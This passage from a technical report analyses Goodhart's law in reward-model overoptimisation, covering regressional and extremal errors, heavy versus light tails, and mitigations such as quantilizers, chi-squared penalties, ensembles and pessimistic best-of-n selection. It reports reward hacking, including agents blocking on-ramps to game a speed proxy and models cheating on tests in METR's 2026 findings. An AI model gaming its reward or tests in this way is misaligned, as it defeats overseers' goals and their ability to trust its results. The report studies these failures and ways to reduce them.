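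More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. In one check, training on four times as many comparisons gave much better results, while training on the same comparisons four times changed nothing.

When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the answers started out better and improved less with optimisation. The gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

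Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

#### How far the result generalises

Later experiments have found the same rise and fall in some settings but not others. Khalaf and colleagues saw it in a similar setup, with small reward models trained on labels from a larger one. But when Yano and colleagues tested newer reward models on problems with checkable answers, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates.

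The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It was a reward model of the same family as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlations between reward models might prevent their results from carrying over to real training. Their set-up leaves out any difference between what people choose as labellers and what they actually want.

### What the two constants measure

Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α as the regressional effect. They attribute β mostly to the extremal effect, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation can then lengthen answers past the point where it improves them. On this reading, β shrinks in larger proxies because they score unfamiliar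 answers more accurately.

The reading of α is sound for best-of-n, but α reveals little about what kind of error is at work. Consider exponential tilting with weights exp(λU) for a small λ. It raises the average true value by about λ × Cov(U, V) and uses about λ² × Var(U)/2 nats of KL divergence. Expressed in d, the early gain in true value is

√2 × ρ × σ_V × d,

where ρ is again the correlation between score and true value. This holds whether or not the errors are Gaussian or independent. The initial slope therefore shows how well the score predicts true value among ordinary answers, but not why the prediction is imperfect.

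For reinforcement learning, the split between α and β is partly arbitrary. The fitted curve has infinite slope at d = 0, so α is not its initial slope. The researchers say the formula probably fails near zero. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would also move part of the β term into α, because β multiplies log d.

A different prediction separates the two constants more usefully. Suppose developers divide training into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each round. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

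d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

Fresh comparisons therefore reduce the loss associated with β but leave α unchanged. The formula is extrapolated from single-round results and cannot hold for very large k.

### Could the tails have been heavy after all?

Kwa and colleagues found that open reward models give light-tailed scores, and they proved that light-tailed, independent errors allow true value to grow without limit. They conclude that the 2022 results probably differ from this prediction because error and true value are dependent. They suggest that optimizing a policy toward high errors may activate features of the reward model that people dislike.

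A footnote in the paper gives two other possibilities. A better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones did not.

The proxy scores from 2022 are evidence against heavy tails in OpenAI's models. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the winner's average score would grow by a factor of 1.3 for a Gaussian, 1.6 for an exponential and 4.3 for a power law with index 3. The actual scores grew roughly in line with the square root of KL divergence, which rises by a factor of 1.3 over the same range. The fit was imperfect, but under a power law with a low index the scores would have grown much faster.

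The theorem on light tails describes only the limit of optimisation, so it doesn't rule out a fall in true reward before that limit. In the earlier example where one error in a hundred comes from a much wider Gaussian, the errors are light-tailed and independent, yet best-of-n loses most of its gain between 50 and 1,000 candidates. Errors of this kind would also have been visible in the experiments' proxy scores. In the example, the winner's proxy score rises about sixfold between n = 10 and n = 1,000, while the square root of KL divergence only doubles.

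Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if two independent variables have an exactly Gaussian sum, each of them must be Gaussian. So if proxy scores were exactly Gaussian and errors were independent of true value, both value and error would be Gaussian, and true value would keep rising with the score. Real scores are only roughly Gaussian, so the theorem doesn't rule out independent errors. But if scores are nearly Gaussian and true value still falls as they rise, the fall is hard to explain unless errors depend on true value.

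A best-of-n gold score clearly below the starting level would prove that the errors depend on true value, because best-of-n with independent errors never gives a worse average than a random draw. The fitted best-of-n curve does eventually go below zero, but only where it is extrapolated beyond the data. A similar drop under reinforcement learning would be weaker evidence, because training can damage a model in ways unrelated to the reward.

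### Dependent errors when everything is Gaussian

*Dependence* covers many different relationships, and some of them do no harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse the simplest case, in which value and error are jointly Gaussian but correlated. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The covariance between score and true value is then a + c, and the variance of the score is a + b + 2c. Each extra point of score therefore adds

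(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true value on average. With c = 0, this is the usual shrinkage factor.

The denominator is a variance, so the sign of the slope depends only on a + c. True value rises with the score over the whole range if the two are positively correlated, and falls over the whole range if they are negatively correlated. A joint Gaussian distribution therefore cannot produce a turning point like the one in the 2022 experiment, where true value rises and then falls.

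Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error. This guarantees a positive slope, because the covariance c cannot exceed √(ab) in size, but the assumption is stricter than necessary. Even if the error has four times the variance of the true value, the slope is still positive as long as c is greater than −a.

They also conclude that a positive covariance lowers the expected true value and a negative one raises it. This is correct when comparing options with the same score, but not when comparing at the same strength of selection.

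| Covariance | True value per point of score | True value of the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.08 | 2.81 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 3.10 |

When the error covaries positively with true reward, the reward model exaggerates real differences. Each extra point of score then corresponds to a smaller gain in true reward, but the ranking is more accurate, so an employer who picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates gets a better one.

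### How a nearly perfect proxy can fail

*Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, describes it as surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimising something close to the real goal is worse than not optimising at all. This is impossible if errors are independent of true value, but if they can depend on it, a simple version of the length example is such a model.

Suppose a reward model scores answers purely by length. Let L be an answer's length in standard deviations above the average, and let the answer's true value be L − 0.2 × L², which rises until L reaches 2.5 and then falls. If L is Gaussian among the starting model's answers, their scores and true values have a correlation of 0.96, so the reward model would look excellent in an ordinary test.

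Exponential tilting raises the average of L to √2 × d and leaves its variance at 1, so the average of L² becomes 2d² + 1. The gain in true value over the starting average is therefore

√2 × d − 0.4 × d² = d × (1.41 − 0.4 × d).

This is the same form that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n results. The gain peaks at 3.1 nats and falls to zero by 12.5. With best-of-n on the same answers, the gain peaks at about 120 candidates.

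The tails in this example don't indicate that true value will fall, since the score is Gaussian and the error, 0.2 × L², has a light tail. True value falls because the error increases with length faster than the score does. Gao and colleagues mention that in their other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones.

The fall after the peak points to dependence, because under exponential tilting the gain in true value may level off but never falls when the error is independent. The early part of the curve would not reveal this mechanism, since an independent, right-skewed error also subtracts a term proportional to KL divergence from the square-root law, at least at first.

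### A light-tailed, unbiased error that still does harm

In the length example, the reward model systematically overrates the longest answers. But true value can also fall when the error averages zero at every level of true value, as in the counterexample by Kwa and colleagues from the discussion of KL penalties. There, true values are standard Gaussian, only those between −1 and 1 have errors (with standard deviation 2), and the average true value approaches 1 under strict selection.

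Selection gets near that limit only at absurd thresholds, and what happens before then is more relevant in practice.

| Threshold | Options kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.57 |
| 20 | about 1 in 10²² | 0.77 |

Over any range that an employer could use, the average true value rises, falls by more than half, and recovers only slightly.

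The harm comes from making some errors smaller. If every candidate had an error with standard deviation 2, the top 1.8% would have an average true value of 1.1 instead of 0.32. In the counterexample, the employer measures the best candidates perfectly, so luck never raises their scores, and ordinary candidates with lucky errors overtake them. Improving a reward model's accuracy only on the best answers could therefore lower the true reward of the answers it selects.

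### When true value falls without limit

Theorem 6 of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives an even worse case. The true value V is never positive, and −V is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The errors have mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but their upper tail follows a power law whose index falls from 4 for the best options towards 3 as V gets worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value falls without limit.

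To see why, measure the threshold t in units of the error's typical size, and let w be the amount by which V is below zero. The number of passing options with a given w is then roughly proportional to

exp(−w) × t^(−3 − 1/(1 + w)).

Very bad options are rare, so the first factor gives more weight to small losses. The second gives more weight to large losses, because very bad options have heavier-tailed errors. As t grows, the second factor matters more and the average loss rises.

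The average loss grows extremely slowly, however, roughly like the square root of ln t. It is 1 before selection and about 3.5 when t is a million, a value that fewer than one option in 10¹⁸ would reach. An average loss of 10 would require a t of about 10⁴⁵. The theorem shows that no floor exists for unbiased errors of fixed variance, but this example would not produce a disaster in any real selection. A larger difference between the tails would do harm much sooner.

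#### Does a lighter tail make things worse?

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which a *lighter* error tail seems to do more harm. True values are exponential with mean 1, so the worst possible value is 0. The error has a power-law tail, and options with low true values are much more likely to have large errors. If the error's smallest value is η and its tail index is k, the average true value above a high threshold t is approximately

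(η/t)^k.

The average goes to zero, the worst possible value, and falls faster when the index k is larger. For a threshold 100 times η, the average is 0.0001 when k = 2 and 0.000001 when k = 3.

The comparison is misleading because the same threshold keeps fewer options when the tail is lighter. The probability of an error above t is also (η/t)^k, so the threshold keeps one option in 10,000 in the first case and one in a million in the second. Once selection is very strict, the average true value in this example equals the fraction kept, whatever the tail index.

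In this construction, changing the index stretches or compresses the large errors but keeps their order, so the same options win once selection is strict enough for errors to decide the ranking. The harm comes entirely from the link between large errors and low true values. Under less strict selection, a lighter tail helps because it gives true value more influence on the ranking.

#### A simulated recommender system

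Dependence between value and error can also arise from feedback. *On Goodhart's law* simulates a system that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards past recommendations. The designers set only the size of the system's adjustments, which they choose by predicting the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. They assume the user's original taste counts as much as 50 past recommendations, but it counts only as much as five, so they underestimate how much recommendations change the user's taste.

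Across 100,000 settings drawn at random, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had an actual score of 56,539. The setting with the highest predicted score, 61,099, actually scored 986, less than 2% of the best available. This example shows that the setting with the highest prediction can be very bad even when the overall correlation is high and the designers' model is wrong in only one respect. The paper does not treat the example as strong evidence about real recommender systems.

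### Is independent noise the wrong model?

The review mentioned earlier, posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, objects to modeling a proxy as true value plus independent noise. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy works in the situations that inspired it and fails in others. For example, smiles are a fair sign of happiness among ordinary people, but counting them would be almost useless as a measure of happiness in a world with more smiling mannequins than people.

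The algebra supports this objection. If the error is independent of the true value V, each extra point of V adds one point to the proxy U on average, throughout the range. Assuming independence therefore means assuming that the proxy contains all of the true value and differs from it only by something unrelated.

If the proxy U is unrelated to true value V in some situation, the error X there cannot be independent of V. Since X = U − V, each extra point of true value lowers the error by one point on average. In the Gaussian notation, c = −a, and the slope of true value against score is zero.

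*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* anticipates part of this criticism. Besides independence, it names a second strong assumption, that optimisation works like picking at random from the options above a threshold. Training, however, makes some high-scoring outputs easier to learn than others. The post therefore says that anyone who plans to select AI-generated research by its ratings needs one of three things: light-tailed rating errors, a reason to think training differs from selection in an important way, or an explanation of why dependence would work in their favour.

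Light-tailed errors do not by themselves prevent true reward from falling. In the 2022 experiment, the proxy scores grew much as light-tailed scores would, and true reward still fell. A developer who has measured light tails also needs to know which outputs have the large errors.

The independent model is useful despite this objection. In the discussion under the post, a co-author explained that they chose independence to isolate the regressional effect, and that the extremal effect is probably more important overall. The model also provides a baseline for how much harm selection can do when the error is independent of true value. A worse result than that is a sign of dependence.

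### Should these failures still count as regressional?

The answer depends on whether one uses Manheim and Garrabrant's verbal definition or their simple model. The verbal definition covers every example above, because selecting on V + X favours a high X whatever the distribution of X. In the simple model, which has normal noise, true value never falls if the noise is independent.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* takes a position between these two, treating any independent error as regressional, however heavy its tail. This definition has the advantage that independent errors provably cannot make selection worse than chance. It counts the decline with heavy-tailed errors as regressional, but not the length example or Theorem 6.

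Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiment mainly to the extremal effect, whereas Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence. These explanations are compatible, and both apply to the length example. The extremal effect is the proxy's failure on unusual outputs. If we write the score as value plus error, that failure appears as dependence between the two terms.

The boundary between regressional and extremal Goodhart is also less clear for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n only returns answers that the starting model could have written. Someone with enough answers and gold scores could measure in advance how true value changes with proxy rank and predict the whole curve, so whether an answer counts as extreme depends on how many answers they have examined. Reinforcement learning can produce answers often that would practically never have appeared in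 such a sample, so the proxy may fail in ways that nobody could have measured beforehand.

Causal failures are equally hard to separate from the regressional effect. Longer answers might be better only because well-informed writers tend to write more, in which case lengthening an answer would not improve it. Gao and colleagues treat causal failure as a generalisation of the regressional effect and expect the two to look alike in their experiment. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) instead classifies failures by causal structure, including the case where a hidden common cause links proxy and goal.

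Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their results, because they considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might stop working for more capable models. The cheating METR found in 2026 makes that warning more relevant, because if a model looks for flaws in a test, the reward errors will be largest on the tasks it cannot do honestly.

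The original idea of regression to the mean involved luck, and reward models fit that idea poorly. A pupil's luck can change on a second exam, but a reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time. Its error becomes random only if we imagine training it again on different comparisons. Some errors would then change, such as extra reward for a phrase that happened to appear in a few preferred answers. Others would recur in every new model, because the people who supply the comparisons share the same bias or the training data never included answers of that kind.

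## How can the loss be reduced?

The best correction is to rank options by their expected true value given the score, instead of by the score. This requires a good model of the errors, which developers rarely have. Other methods require less information about the errors, but most sacrifice some true value when the errors are harmless.

### Ranking by expected true value

If a selector knows the distributions of true value and error, picking the option with the highest expected true value given its score, E[V | U = u], does at least as well on average as any other rule based only on the scores. Using this expectation in place of the score also removes the shortfall.

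With Gaussian errors of equal size, the correction lowers the high scores but keeps their order. The order can change when some options have larger errors than others. Suppose candidates' true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One candidate scores 3 in a short interview whose error has a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 2 in a long interview whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Their expected true values are 0.6 and 1.6, so the employer should hire the second.

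The order can also change when all options have the same error distribution. In the running example, 99% of errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have a standard deviation of 10. Expected true value peaks at 1.90 for a score of about 4.3 and then falls. A candidate who scores 5 should rank level with one who scores 3.1, and a candidate who scores 8 should rank level with one who scores 0.16. These are the winner's average true values under three rules:

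| Candidates | Highest score | Highest score after clipping at 3 | Highest expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.90 |

With the corrected ranking, adding candidates never does harm, because the winner changes only when a new candidate has a higher expected true value.

The correction is sensitive to how common large errors are assumed to be. If they occurred once in a million candidates, the best score to choose would be about 7.2. An employer who assumed this when the real rate was one in a hundred would prefer a candidate scoring 7 to one scoring 4, even though the candidate scoring 7 has an expected true value of only 0.08.

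An employer could instead estimate the curve from candidates whose true value is known, as tail calibration and HedgeTune do for language models. But only about three candidates in 1,000 score above 5, so even a large sample would contain little evidence about that part of the curve, which matters most.

### Limiting selection

A simpler protection is to stop selecting before the harm begins, which in the running example means interviewing about 50 candidates. Another is to use a *quantilizer*, which ranks the outputs of a starting distribution by score and draws at random from the top fraction q. Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists them among the ways to avoid reward hacking.

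Like any threshold rule, a random draw from the top fraction q of outputs makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the average harm from any kind of bad output grows by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is disastrous and loses 1,000 points. A random draw from the top 2% loses at most 0.5 points on average to disasters, even if the reward model ranks every disastrous answer at the top. With that same ranking, best-of-10,000 would return a disastrous answer about 9.5% of the time and lose about 95 points on average.

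This guarantee requires no knowledge of the errors, but choosing a good q does. When the errors are harmless, drawing at random from the top fraction q also yields a lower average true value than taking the highest-scoring option. If true value and error are both Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a random draw from the top 2% has an average true value of 1.71, compared with 2.29 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 options.

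*Clipping* has almost the same effect as a threshold. It replaces every score above some level c with c, so all options above c tie. If the selector breaks ties at random and at least one option scores above c, the winner is a random draw from those options, exactly as with a threshold at c. In the running example, the best level is just under 3 and gives an average true value of 1.45.

Under a KL penalty, a clipped score limits optimisation in the same way as a pass-or-fail checker. With c = 3 in the running example, the KL divergence of the optimal policy stays below 3.9 nats however small β is.

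#### When clipping discards true value

Clipping can lose a lot of value when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with capped rewards. Suppose profits have a power-law tail with index 2 and a minimum of 1, and the score measures them perfectly. The best of 10,000 strategies then earns about 177 on average. If the score is clipped at 10, the top 1% of strategies all get the same score, so the selector chooses among them at random and earns 20 on average.

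Clipping is safer when the reward is not the real goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of research on Atari games, where researchers clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. To decide whether to clip, a selector has to know whether extreme scores are more likely to reflect extreme value or extreme error, which the selector cannot tell from the scores alone.

### Penalties stronger than KL divergence

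KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. The *chi-squared divergence* depends on the ratio itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x) − 1]².

Chi-squared divergence equals the average of P(x)/Q(x) over outputs drawn from P, minus 1. An output that has become a million times more likely counts as a million in this average, but only as 13.8 in the average that defines KL divergence.

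A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits how much the average error can rise. Because P/Q − 1 averages zero under Q, the change in average error is

E_P[X] − E_Q[X] = E_Q[(P/Q − 1) × (X − E_Q[X])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

E_P[X] − E_Q[X] ≤ √(χ²(P‖Q) × Var(X)).

The variance is taken under the starting model. The inequality holds for any error with a finite variance, including heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on true value. It gives no finite bound if the variance is infinite, as with a power law of index 2 or less.

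The inequality rules out policies that combine a very high score with a very small KL divergence. The comparison below uses the power-law error with index 3 from the discussion of KL penalties.

| Errors made more common | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |
| Above 1,000,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ |

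The variance of this error is 0.75, so any policy that raises the average error by 15 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

#### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to bound the change in true value. They assume only that score and true value have a positive correlation r under the starting policy. In this report's notation, their bound is

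(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

In the proof, the score and the true value are measured in standard deviations, so the score equals r times the true value plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with true value and has variance 1 − r². The inequality for errors limits how much the remainder's average can rise, so any further gain in score must come from true value.

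One recommended approach is to maximise the expected score minus σ_U × √(1 − r²) × √χ², where r is the correlation between the proxy and true value. The penalty shrinks as this correlation strengthens and is zero when it is perfect. A developer has to know r but not the shape of the error distribution.

The guarantee covers only fairly mild selection. The chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 for large n. If scores are Gaussian and r is 0.9, the bound guarantees an improvement only up to about 57 candidates. The bound must hold for the worst possible relationship between score and true value, so it stops guaranteeing improvement long before most proxies would fail. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing any improvement is difficult in general.

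The penalties were tested in five environments, each with a proxy reward and a true reward. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward was based on total commute time. Without a penalty, the trained vehicles blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best version and strength of each penalty. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

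| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | Best KL penalty | Best chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,250 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72,600 | −599,000 | −48,900 | −47,600 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. Chi-squared did better than KL in four of the five environments, but its lead in RLHF was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In glucose monitoring, whether the penalty compared the policies' actions or the states they reached mattered more than the choice between chi-squared and KL. Penalties on differences in states produced the large gains in the table, while penalties on differences in actions produced no improvement over the starting policy.

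*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) applies the same idea to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper proves that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting in this setting. Its chi-squared version changes one line of the method, and the guarantee only requires the training data to cover one good policy, not every possible policy.

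#### A worst-case guarantee can be a poor compromise

The policy that maximises the expected score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence multiplies each output's starting probability by

max(0, (U − λ)/β),

where λ is whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows in proportion to the score above λ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

In the running example, even this slower growth gives too much weight to rare large errors. For a standard Gaussian true value V and an independent error, the policy's expected true value is P(U > λ) divided by the average of max(0, U − λ). It peaks at 1.08 when λ is near 1.5 and falls to 0.58 when λ is 3, while a simple threshold reaches 1.45. With λ at 1.5, a candidate who scores 23 gets 14 times the weight of one who scores 3, although the lower scorer is better on average.

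The chi-squared penalty limits the damage from unknown errors but does not make the best use of a score whose errors are understood. If β is too small, strong selection can still lose the gain in true value.

### Combining several proxies

Selectors can also reduce the error by averaging several proxies' scores for each option. If k proxies have independent Gaussian errors of equal variance, averaging divides the error variance by k. When each proxy's error has the same variance as the true value, using five proxies instead of one raises the expected share of a high score that reflects true value from a half to five sixths.

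Averaging helps less when the errors have power-law tails. A very large average almost always comes from one enormous error, which must be k times as large as the average it produces. With tail index a, this gives

P(average error > x) ≈ k × P(X > kx) = k^(1−a) × P(X > x).

Five proxies with an index of 3 make very large errors 25 times rarer, but the tail index is still 3.

Taking the median of several proxies raises the tail index of the error. For an odd number k of proxies, the median error exceeds x only if at least (k + 1)/2 of the errors do. The probability of this is roughly proportional to P(X > x) raised to the power (k + 1)/2, where X is the error of a single proxy. If X has tail index a, the median error has tail index a × (k + 1)/2. With five proxies, an index of 3 becomes 9.

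Suppose a single error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 options. The average of five errors exceeds 10 about once in 25,000 options, and the median about once in 100 million. The median's error is still heavy-tailed, so selection could still lose the gain in true value, but it would have to be much stronger.

Taking the lowest of the five scores would raise the index to 15. But one large negative error would then be enough to rule out an excellent option, and such errors would affect the combined score about five times as often as with one proxy.

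The median is also somewhat less precise than the average when errors are Gaussian. For five errors with variance 1, the median's variance is 0.29, compared with 0.20 for the average.

#### Shared errors

These gains depend on the proxies' errors being independent. If every proxy has the same error on an option, their average and median have that error too. If half the variance of each proxy's error is shared by all the proxies and the rest is independent, averaging five proxies lowers the error variance only to 60% of a single proxy's, and no number of proxies can lower it below 50%.

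In the running example, if five interviewers make rare large errors independently, three or more of them will make one for only about one candidate in 100,000. But if one candidate in a hundred tells a convincing lie that fools all five, the median includes the large error as often as a single score does.

Reward models are likely to share errors when developers train them on the same comparisons or build them from the same language model. The titles of two papers suggest that combining several reward models in an ensemble has a partial benefit: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) and *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023).

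Adding proxies that fail for different reasons should therefore help more than retraining the same proxy several times. To predict the benefit, a developer needs to know how often the proxies overrate the same outputs, especially the highest-scoring ones. A low correlation between their errors on ordinary outputs does not establish this.

### New selection rules for language models

Recent papers apply these ideas to choosing among answers that a language model has already written. Their recommendations differ because they use different measures of the reward model's error and of how well the selection works.

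#### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's quality by ε², its mean squared error on the starting model's answers. They also use *coverage*, C, defined as one plus the chi-squared divergence from the starting model to the policy they want to match. C is large if the starting model rarely writes the answers this policy favours.

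One upper bound on the regret of best-of-n has two main parts. The first shrinks like C/n because a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain a good one, while the second grows like √(n × ε²) because a larger pool also contains more errors to exploit. The second part agrees with the inequality for average error, since best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of about n/2.

With the best choice of n, the guaranteed regret is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), and the paper proves that best-of-n cannot do better in general. The paper's alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, has a regret roughly proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 and we ignore the other factors, the regret is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for *InferenceTimePessimism*.

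The method uses the chi-squared weights from above:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max(0, (U − λ)/β) average 1.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first accepted answer.

As the number of answers, n, grows, the result approaches a fixed distribution determined by β, so the guarantee stops getting worse once n is large enough. The method needs a number of answers roughly proportional to R/β, where R is the largest possible reward. Imitating a KL-penalised policy in the same way can take about exp(R/β) answers.

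Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on three sets of questions (GSM8K, MATH, and parts of MMLU) with four reward models. They compared it with best-of-8,192 on answers by Phi-3-Mini. With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule raised it by 12.4%.

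The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used the best β for each case but did not tune n. They suspect the differences were small because every answer was either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case.

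To choose β by the theory, a developer needs to know both ε and C. Neither can be calculated from the scores alone.

#### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues try to set the penalty's strength separately for each prompt. Their method, *Best-of-Tails*, uses the *Tsallis divergence*, a family of measures with a parameter α that includes KL divergence (α = 1) and chi-squared divergence (α = 2). When α is between 1 and 2, the weight on an answer grows faster than linearly with its score but slower than exponentially.

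The method applies its version of the Hill estimator to the gaps between the top rescaled scores and their maximum of 1. If the estimate is κ, it sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. A larger κ therefore moves the rule towards chi-squared and makes it more cautious.

They tested the method on the same three kinds of question, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. They also used AlpacaFarm, where another reward model supplied the "true" score. They report that best-of-n often improved and then got worse as n grew, and that the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true scores than the pessimistic rule, without the later decline seen in best-of-n.

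The link to heavy-tailed errors is weaker than the name suggests. In the model, the probability that a score is within u of the maximum, which is 1, is u^(1/κ). When κ is 10, the case labeled heavy-tailed, 79% of answers score above 0.9, compared with one in ten billion when κ is 0.1, the case labeled light-tailed. A few overrated answers that score far above all the others could therefore give a low κ, which makes the rule less cautious.

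The estimate also describes the distribution of the scores, not of the errors. A perfect reward model and a useless one could produce the same distribution of scores, and the method would treat them identically. It works only if the shape of that distribution indicates how far the highest scores can be trusted. Hsu and colleagues add that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 answers and unreliable when the distribution has several peaks, and that their formula for α is a heuristic.

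#### Win rate instead of average value

Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-n more favourably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the selected answer is better than a random answer from the starting model, with ties counted as half.

It measures the reward model's error in a similar way, by how often the model disagrees with the true reward about which of two random answers is better. Multiplying every score by ten changes the mean squared error but not this pairwise error or the winner of best-of-n. People also usually judge answers by comparing them, so Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward exists in such cases.

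Best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves nearly the best possible win rate, given the pairwise error and how well the starting model covers good answers. The chi-squared rule can do arbitrarily worse by this measure. Both results are mathematical proofs, presented without experiments.

A large n can still reduce the win rate, so one proposal is to choose at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the answers. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With 1,000 answers and M = 50, it picks randomly from the 20 highest-scoring ones. The method follows from a penalty that applies only when an answer becomes more than M times as likely as before. Past that point, the penalty is at least as large as any possible gain in score, so the optimal policy makes the top 1/M of answers M times as likely and gives the rest zero probability.

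The rule needs no estimate of the error's tail, but the best M depends on the pairwise error and on the starting model's coverage. The guarantee is also weak for realistic reward models. Its upper bound on the lost win rate is at least M times the pairwise error, so if a reward model misranks 17% of pairs, the bound exceeds 100% once M reaches 6.

The two conclusions about best-of-n are compatible, because win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. Suppose a selection rule returns a disastrous answer once in a hundred attempts, and each one reduces the true value by 1,000 points. These answers lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, but they lower the average true value by 10 points. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good average reward. Win rate may be an adequate measure for a chatbot whose worst answers are only unhelpful,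 but not for an agent that could delete a company's database.
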